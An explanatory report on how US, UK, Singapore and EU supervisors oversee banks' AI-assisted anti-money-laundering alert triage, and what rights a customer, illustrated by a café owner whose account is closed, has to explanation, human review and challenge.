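On 4 November 2026, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54), a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. The OCC took the term "super intelligence" from a recent executive order and uses it for the technologies it previously called artificial intelligence. According to a footnote, the OCC prepared the document with AI assistance, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

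The framework has sixteen components, grouped under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Examiners may use them alongside existing practices, but they should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. A missed SAR, for example, remains a compliance failure whether or not AI contributed to it. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), stresses that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks and creates no enforceable standards.

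The framework distinguishes two kinds of human oversight. With a human in the loop, a person reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it, as when an investigator accepts or rejects every recommendation. With a human on the loop, a person actively monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. For example, if the system closes alerts by itself, a manager might watch daily alarms and be able to switch off automatic closing. Reviewing a monthly sample of closed alerts would hardly qualify on its own, because the system could repeat the same mistake for weeks before anyone intervened.

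The choice between the two depends on factors such as consequences, autonomy, reversibility and volume. Reversibility is hard to judge in triage because a bank can easily reopen a dismissed alert but may never discover that it should.

The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. According to the OCC, a bank may classify each use by its potential consequences, how much agency the bank transfers to the system, and the degree of human oversight, rather than by how advanced the technology is. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

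By the same reasoning, a small model that dismisses alerts automatically belongs in a higher tier than a frontier model that drafts SAR narratives for investigators to check. A bank that sorted its systems by model size or novelty could easily rank the two in the wrong order.

**Testing.** The range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may vary with the importance of the use. The framework also allows for systems that give different answers to the same prompt or that a vendor continually updates. A fixed annual validation suits neither kind of system. If changes were spread randomly across model endpoints at the rate Chauvin and colleagues measured, more than a third of endpoints would change between annual validations.

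Monitoring may cover rare events that could do serious harm, such as missed trafficking cases, as well as average performance.

Before deployment and after any material change, a bank may document what the system is and isn't designed to do, who can use it, which data it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. A validated quality envelope already contains much of this. It also includes measured error limits, which are useful because a list of permitted tasks doesn't show that the system does any of them well.

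The framework mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do, so a bank can't violate it. But banks will probably use it to prepare for questions that examiners are likely to ask, such as who monitors a triage model. Morrison Foerster similarly concludes that the framework shows which considerations examiners may apply.

### What state examiners may ask

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS) published its own guide for inspecting AI seven weeks before the OCC did. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the guide contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. CSBS members supervise 79% of US banks by number, but the four largest by assets have national charters, so the OCC supervises them.

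The state guide covers generative AI, which SR 26-2 leaves out. A state-chartered bank also has a federal supervisor, either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, so one examiner could ask detailed questions about its triage model while the other asks only general ones. PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) reports that state regulators were moving AI into routine supervision by November, with "more concrete expectations" for how firms document their use of AI, manage its risks and protect consumers.

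Small banks may find those questions harder to answer than large ones. A small bank may have two or three people in compliance and buy its triage system from a vendor that also supplies hundreds of other banks. It also has few suspicious cases of its own to test the system on. Several small banks could pool constructed cases, but each would still have to check that the answers fit its own policy and customers.

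### Duties when a vendor supplies the model

A bank that buys a triage system remains responsible for the decisions made with it. The banking agencies' 2023 guidance on third-party relationships covers each stage of a vendor relationship: planning, selection, contract, monitoring and termination. The agencies also have statutory power, under the Bank Service Company Act, to examine certain services that a vendor performs for a bank as if the bank performed them itself.

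The FDIC, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the National Credit Union Administration have proposed new guidance on third-party risk management, and on 13 November 2026 they extended the comment period (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026). A bank negotiating a contract now can't assume that the proposal will be adopted unchanged.

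SR 26-2 says that validation is still important when a vendor withholds its code, data or methods. It advises banks to learn what they can about a product's design, development data and performance, and to keep checking its results. SR 26-2 doesn't cover language models, but this is sensible advice for them too, because a bank can run its own reference cases through a proprietary model without access to the weights.

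A bank's contract with its model vendor determines how well the bank can test and document the model. The bank needs to know which model version it is using, receive notice before that version changes, and keep access to the old version long enough to test the new one. It also needs the exact requests and replies for its own records. If the vendor refuses all of this, the bank cannot run a proper release gate, however good the vendor's own tests are.

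When banks rely on a few suppliers, one faulty update to a shared agent could make hundreds of them miss the same scheme. Criminals could then move money between those banks without triggering a report. SR 26-2 asks each bank to consider how its own models might fail together, but no bank can see this wider risk by examining only its own alerts.

### How the UK, Singapore and the EU differ

Other supervisors ask for many of the same controls, but they differ in whom they hold responsible and how much force their guidance has.

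| | Validation | Named responsibility | Vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | SR 26-2 excludes language models | BSA compliance officer, by law | Guidance, plus some powers to examine vendors |
| UK | Independent validation, for banks with approved capital models | Senior managers approved by regulators | Vendor models held to the bank's own standard |
| Singapore (proposal of November 2025) | Controls in proportion to risk, including for generative AI | Board and senior management | Includes AI from third parties |
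| EU | No single standard for AML models | Management body | Binding contract terms for technology suppliers |

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks, set out its model risk principles in supervisory statement SS1/23, in force since May 2024. Its definition of a model is broader than the US one because it allows qualitative outputs, so a recommendation to dismiss an alert fits more naturally under it than under a definition that requires a quantitative estimate. The statement does not exclude generative AI, but it applies only to firms with permission to use their own models to calculate capital, which leaves out many smaller banks.

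The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises conduct and banks' AML controls, has relied on its existing rules instead of writing separate ones for AI. Those rules include the senior managers regime, which requires regulatory approval for a bank's money laundering reporting officer and lets regulators take action against a senior manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. Under SS1/23, a named senior manager should have overall responsibility for model risk management.

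The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025, covering generative AI and AI agents. The guidelines would have financial institutions keep an inventory of their AI and judge each use by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. They are not law, but how well a firm follows them can affect how the authority assesses the firm's risk. By contrast, US agencies have promised not to criticise a bank for departing from SR 26-2.

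The EU has stronger rules on technology suppliers. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, makes a bank's management body ultimately responsible for technology risk and requires specific terms in supplier contracts. For critical functions, these terms include rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and a plan for leaving it. From July 2027, the EU's new AML regulation will also require firms to make one member of their management body responsible for AML compliance, and will bar them from outsourcing approval of the criteria for detecting suspicious transactions. Separate EU rules limit automated decisions about customers.

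*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans because of rapid advances in AI. It relies on unnamed sources, and the concern is mainly with cyberattacks and market disruption, but a triage system needs a recovery plan too. If a bank has to switch off a model that closes 6,000 alerts a month, it needs enough investigators to review those alerts, which will be difficult if it has cut staff because the model was handling them.

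The US also assigns some responsibilities to named people. The BSA compliance officer is accountable for the AML programme, and FinCEN fined U.S. Bank's former chief operational risk officer personally. SR 26-2 describes naming those responsible for developing, validating and monitoring a model as good practice, and the OCC framework mentions accountable executives and owners for each use. This does not necessarily give every AI agent an owner. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, asks whether a bank could name the person accountable for each agent in its critical processes "without making a phone call first".

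Naming an accountable person helps only if that person can stop the system. If the owner of a triage model has to ask the head of operations before switching off automatic closing, the firm should name the head of operations, who makes the actual decision. Naming the investigator who clicked "accept" would only shift the blame, as Green warns.

### Whether the missing US rules help banks or expose them

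The argument for leaving language models out of the guidance is that detailed rules would soon be out of date. Stanley (2026) says in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that regulators have signalled that the pace of progress makes definitive guidance impractical. For example, a rule requiring a model to give the same answer every time could have pushed banks towards weaker but more consistent models.

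Flexibility may also help banks replace poor review processes, because a long approval process would delay the improvement that a well-tested model could bring. The OCC framework notes that AI can improve the detection of financial crime and free skilled staff for more valuable work.

Patrick Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners can manage without new rules. He acknowledges that the recent federal guidance set none, but maintains that examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely.

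Critics reply that banks still bear the legal risk without knowing what standard they have to meet. Stanley stresses that banks must deal with the risks even if regulators say nothing. DefenseStorm makes the same point, though it sells services to banks worried about these risks. Examiners are already asking questions. Anand and colleagues report that three top US regulators wanted to know, among other things, whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems.

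Banks are most exposed to supervisory criticism after something goes wrong. A bank might test its model on 300 suspicious cases, find no misses and start closing alerts automatically. If investigators later discover a trafficking ring among the closed alerts, an examiner could argue that 300 cases were too few or that the sample contained too little trafficking, and the bank would only then learn how much testing was expected.

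Some state officials see the gap as a danger to the public rather than to banks. In September 2026, a group of attorneys general warned Congress that AI threatens the financial system. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that they wanted Congress to do the opposite of the federal banking agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance.

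Both sides of the debate over SR 26-2's exclusion of language models have a point, but they overstate how much including the models would have changed. The guidance sets no error limits and doesn't protect a bank that follows it, so a bank with a covered model faces much the same uncertainty as a bank with an excluded one. The exclusion also gives banks little freedom, because they must still detect and report suspicious activity. It mainly affects banks where staff would otherwise have used the guidance to persuade managers to pay for testing.

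Banks that want a ready-made structure can also use a version of the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk framework adapted for financial services. It is one of a set of AI resources for the financial sector that the Treasury began releasing in February 2026. It includes a questionnaire on how far a firm has adopted AI and a matrix that matches risks with controls (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). The framework can help a bank find missing controls, but the bank still has to test whether its controls work.

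Supervisors could reduce the uncertainty further by giving more specific answers. The OCC's 2019 letter on automatic SAR filing is a good model because it approved one narrow process under stated conditions. A national bank that wants to close structuring alerts automatically could first ask for a similar letter and support the request with its reference cases, error limits and sampling plan.

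## What the law gives the customer

If a bank closes the café owner's account because a language model recommended it and an employee accepted the recommendation, her legal rights depend on where she lives and what kind of service she has lost.

| Law | Decisions it covers | What the customer can demand |
|---|---|---|
| EU anti-money-laundering regulation, Article 76 (from 10 July 2027) | Refusing or ending a relationship after an automated or AI process | An explanation and a chance to challenge the decision |
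| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | Significant decisions based solely on automated processing | Human review, a hearing for her side, and information about the logic |
| EU AI Act (high-risk duties from 2 December 2027) | Credit scoring, but not fraud detection | An explanation of the AI system's role |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information, a hearing for her side, and human review |
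| US credit laws | Refused credit, or a refusal based on a consumer report | The main reasons, or the source of the report and a free copy |

Data protection law protects people, not companies. The café owner is a sole trader, so she can rely on it fully. If she ran the café through a limited company, the law would cover only data about her personally.

### Which decisions need a person under Article 76

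The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) is its new AML law. From July 2027, Article 76 will let banks make decisions through automated processes, including AI, on three conditions:

1. The system uses only data that the bank obtained through customer due diligence, which includes identity checks and monitoring of the account.
2. Certain decisions have "meaningful human intervention" to ensure that they are accurate and appropriate.
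3. The customer can get an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a SAR.

The second condition covers only some of the decisions in AML work:

| Decision | Does Article 76 require a person? |
|---|---|
| Refuse a new customer | Yes |
| Close an existing customer's account | Yes |
| Refuse a one-off transaction for someone without an account | Yes |
| Apply stricter or lighter due diligence | Yes |
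| Dismiss or escalate an alert | No |
| Hold a payment from an existing account | No |
| File a SAR | No, but under Article 69 the compliance officer must send it |

The third triage outcome, to keep monitoring the customer, is harder to classify. Monitoring is part of due diligence, so a decision to watch the café's account more closely probably needs a person. A bank whose model assigns "monitor" automatically should check whether that outcome changes how the bank treats the customer.

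Article 76 therefore leaves banks free to close alerts automatically. This makes sense in a rule that protects customers, because a wrong dismissal harms victims of crime, not the café owner. Those victims have no right to challenge a dismissal and will probably never hear of it. The bank still has to assess suspicious activity properly, and Article 77 requires it to keep a record of each assessment even if it files no report, which US banks don't have to do.

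The regulation doesn't define "meaningful". But the right to challenge is a separate condition, so a person apparently has to intervene in every decision on the list, whether or not the customer complains. The intervention is meant to ensure accuracy, and an employee who accepts every recommendation without reading it can't do that.

Article 75 adds that a bank may not refuse or drop a customer because of information from another bank unless it has assessed that information itself. Banks may share a model's output only after adequate human oversight. Without these rules, the café owner could lose her accounts at several banks because of one model's mistake.

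### When a human decision is still "solely" automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, bars decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal effects on a person or affect her in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with her, authorised by law, or based on her explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, she can still contest the decision, give her side and ask for a person to intervene. A law that authorises such decisions must contain its own safeguards.

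The leading case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) from the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), concerns a woman who failed to get a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her what her credit score was but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

The CJEU disagreed. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", so the CJEU held that the score played a "determining role" and that calculating it was itself an automated decision. The CJEU also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a firm has to comply even if no customer complains.

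The ruling doesn't settle what happens when a bank's own model makes a recommendation and a bank employee decides. The CJEU wanted to close a gap that arose because one company produced the score and another used it. The lender couldn't explain the score, and the agency would have had no duty to explain it. That gap doesn't exist when a bank runs its own model, but a vendor that sends the same kind of risk score to hundreds of banks is in much the same position as SCHUFA.

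Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the outcome in SCHUFA depended on a factual finding about how strongly lenders relied on the score. A bank's own figures could therefore count against it. The relevant figure is the share of recommended refusals that employees follow, which an overall agreement rate can hide. Suppose a model recommends accepting 9,500 applicants and refusing 500, and employees overturn 100 of the refusals and nothing else. Their overall agreement rate is 99%, but they follow only 80% of the recommended refusals.

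Even this share doesn't show whether the employees are exercising any judgement, since careful and inattentive reviewers can have the same override rate. A bank can tell them apart by planting wrong refusals among the cases they review. If employees catch 41 of 50, they usually change the outcome when the model is wrong, so they are making the decision. If they catch only three, the model's answer usually stands even when it is wrong, so the decision is effectively automated. A bank with the better result might not win in court, but it could use the result to support its case, provided its employees also have the authority to overrule the model and look at evidence other than its score.

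According to the vendor Meelo, a more recent decision against Uber over deactivated accounts found that the company's human reviews were a formality, with no real examination of the files. Uber disputes the finding and has announced an appeal. Given the experiments on automation bias, a bank shouldn't assume its own reviews would fare better.

### What an explanation has to contain

The second major CJEU ruling began when an Austrian operator refused a customer a mobile phone contract for €10 a month after Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, assessed her automatically. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a law blog, her credit score was good. An Austrian court held that the agency had failed to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment, but it was unclear what information the agency had to provide.

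According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's summary of its judgment, the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. An algorithm alone isn't enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. If the firm believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the firm's interests against the customer's.

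The words "actually applied" are the hardest to satisfy with a language model. The bank could most easily send the model's own rationale, but that may not show what caused the decision, so it is safer to change a fact and run the model again. If the café owner's file listed expected cash takings of €12,000 a week, the bank could raise the figure to €28,000 and see whether the model still recommended closing the account. If it didn't, the bank could tell her that her takings mattered and that evidence of higher takings might change the result. The bank would also have to explain what its employee did with the recommendation.

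Under the GDPR, this right to an explanation applies only if the decision was automated. If an employee really made the decision, the café owner can get a copy of her data but not necessarily an account of the logic. Article 76 closes much of this gap for AML decisions. From July 2027, it will require both human intervention and an explanation for decisions that result from a process involving AI, so a bank will have to explain these decisions even if an employee reviewed them.

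### Changes proposed in 2026

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 of the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, but the article had not yet changed by early December 2026. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal would turn Article 22 from a ban with exceptions into a permission with conditions. The proposal would also loosen the contract exception, so that a firm could call automation necessary even if a person could make the same decision.

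Member states resisted part of this. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise text from the Council, where national governments negotiate, because it appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. But the looser contract test was still in the June draft of the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), with the added condition that a firm should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods.

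The governments agreed on their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that final negotiations can start only once Parliament has a position too. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects that in February.

If the looser test becomes law, it will affect lending more than AML work. A lender could refuse a loan automatically and offer human review afterwards, but Article 76 would still require a person to be involved when a bank refuses an account on money-laundering grounds.

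### What the AI Act treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on a list of high-risk uses. Providers of these systems must manage risks, document the system, keep logs and design it for human oversight. Firms that use them must assign competent people to oversee them. Most AML work is not on the list:

| Compliance use | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Yes |
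| Detecting financial fraud | No, under an express exception |
| Triaging money-laundering alerts | Not listed |
| Matching names against sanctions lists | Not listed |
| Checking that an applicant's face matches her passport | No |
| Monitoring employees' messages to evaluate their conduct | Probably |

The fraud exception applies only to the entry on credit scoring, so it isn't a general exemption for crime prevention. An AML triage system doesn't need it, because it doesn't assess whether someone can repay a loan. But if a bank fed the number of past alerts into its credit scores, the scoring system would be high-risk, and the café owner could pay more for a loan because of alerts that investigators had dismissed. Communications surveillance may also be high-risk, because the list includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers. A compliance team that thinks only about customers could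 easily overlook this.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the table. The Council adopted the amendment on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) presents the changes as helping companies while keeping the law's main provisions.

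The delay doesn't suspend a customer's other rights. Recital 10 of the Act confirms that people keep their data protection rights over solely automated decisions. The Act's right to an explanation, in Article 86, applies only where other EU law doesn't provide one, so it would probably add little for a customer who can use Article 76.

### The UK and the US

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 in February 2026. A firm may now make most significant decisions automatically, as long as it tells the customer about the decision and lets her respond, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or religion. The EU still bans significant automated decisions, with exceptions.

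Under UK law, a decision is solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it. A review that misses nearly every planted error would probably not count as meaningful involvement under this test either. When a firm applies the test, it also has to consider how far the decision relied on profiling.

The Act also lets firms process data to prevent crime without weighing the customer's interests each time, but a firm that relies on this ground can't make a significant decision solely by automated means. A bank that wants to refuse customers automatically therefore needs another legal ground, such as a legal obligation, and should record which one it used.

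Separate UK rules generally require a bank that closes a payment account to give 90 days' notice and an explanation specific enough for the customer to understand. These rules apply to contracts made since 28 April 2026 and have exceptions for suspected crime.

US law gives the strongest rights to people who apply for credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. A lender that uses a language model therefore has to know which facts led to the refusal, and this is the same difficulty as in the Austrian case.

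The Fair Credit Reporting Act also covers some refusals to open a bank account. If a bank refuses the café owner an account because of a consumer report, such as a record of past overdrafts, it must name the agency that supplied the report. She can then get a free copy and dispute any errors. Neither law entitles her to have a person look at her case again. If the bank closes her current account after its own AML review, no general federal law requires it to tell her why.

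### Explaining a decision without tipping off a suspect

A bank that truthfully explains why it closed an account may reveal that it suspects the customer. Article 73 of the European Union's anti-money-laundering regulation forbids a bank to tell a customer that it has reported or will report her, that it has assessed her transactions for suspicion, or that a money-laundering analysis may follow.

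This ban is wider than the exception in Article 76. Article 76 denies the customer an explanation only "in relation to a report", while Article 73 also protects the assessment that comes before a report. If the bank closes the café's account because an investigator found the deposits suspicious, the owner has a right to an explanation, but the bank is not allowed to disclose the main reason. The regulation doesn't specify how to reconcile the two articles. The most workable reading is that the bank must explain the closure as far as it can without revealing the assessment, and must not invent a false reason.

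The bank can often give a true reason. If the café's income doesn't match its profile and the owner hasn't shown where the money came from, the bank hasn't completed its due diligence. It can tell her which documents are missing, as it would tell any customer.

Where there is no such reason, even a vague letter can tip off the customer. Suppose a bank closes 1,000 accounts a year, 50 of them after a SAR. If it gives specific reasons to the other 950 customers and sends a vague letter to these 50, anyone who receives a vague letter can work out that the bank filed a SAR. If the bank also sent vague letters to 450 of the others, only one vague letter in ten would follow a SAR, but those 450 customers would not know what to correct.

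The bank can reduce this problem by giving due-diligence reasons wherever they are true. If it can do so in 40 of the 50 cases, only ten vague letters remain, and sending vague letters to 90 other customers would provide the same cover. But those 90 customers also have a right to an explanation, and Article 76 has no exception that lets a bank withhold it to hide someone else's report.

One solution would be to let an outsider see the full file. The CJEU chose this for trade secrets but didn't rule on tipping off. Article 73 allows disclosure to "competent authorities", a term that covers AML supervisors and criminal investigators but doesn't clearly include data protection authorities. Until legislators or a court settle whether it does, a bank should take legal advice before sending such a file to a data protection authority.

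Held payments raise the same conflict, but the bank has less time to resolve it. Under Article 71, a bank that suspects a payment must hold it until it has filed a report and followed any instructions. If it hears nothing within three working days, it may go ahead with the payment. The café owner will notice that her supplier hasn't received the money and will ask why. The employee or chatbot who answers her shouldn't have access to the case file, because a language model given a file that mentions a SAR might reveal it.

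Article 72 protects the bank and its staff from liability for a mistaken report if they made it in good faith. It does not cover the closure of the account, which the owner can still challenge.

### One challenge from complaint to fresh review

Suppose the café is in an EU country and the bank has filed no report about it. The model recommended closing the account because the cash deposits were more than twice the expected €12,000 a week, and an employee agreed.

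1. **Notice.** On Monday 6 September 2027, the bank writes to the owner that it will close the account on 8 November. EU payment law normally requires two months' notice.
2. **Complaint.** On 13 September, she asks for the reasons and objects that the café has grown. The bank treats her letter both as a challenge under Article 76 and as a request for her data, which it normally has to answer within a month.
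3. **Disclosure check.** The complaints team can't see whether a SAR exists. A small restricted team checks every challenge, including those with no SAR, and returns the reasons that the complaints team may give. Because every case takes the same route, a delay reveals nothing.
4. **Explanation.** On 24 September, the bank tells her that an AI system contributed to the decision and that an employee approved it. The letter explains that her profile lists expected cash takings of €12,000 a week, that her account no longer matches it, and that the bank has no recent evidence of her income. It adds that till records or tax returns could change the result.
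5. **Fresh review.** She sends six months of till records. An investigator who had no part in the first decision, and who has the authority to reverse it, reads the file without seeing the model's recommendation or the first employee's view. The investigator compares the records with the deposits and phones her about two unusual weeks.
6. **Decision.** The records match. On 6 October, the investigator cancels the closure and writes down why. The account has stayed open throughout.
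7. **Correction.** Staff update the profile to €28,000 a week, or the model would probably recommend closure again. They can't delete the mistaken assessment, because the bank has to keep it for five years after the relationship ends, so they attach the new decision to it.

If the till records had raised a real suspicion, the investigator would have reported it separately, and the reply to the owner would not have mentioned it. If the bank had upheld the closure for lack of evidence, it would have told her which evidence was missing and where she could complain next.

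The fresh review matters because outside remedies can take years, and a café that can't pay its suppliers would close long before then. The woman in the SCHUFA case complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, and the authority rejected her complaint in June 2020. The CJEU ruled in December 2023, and the case still had to go back to the German court.
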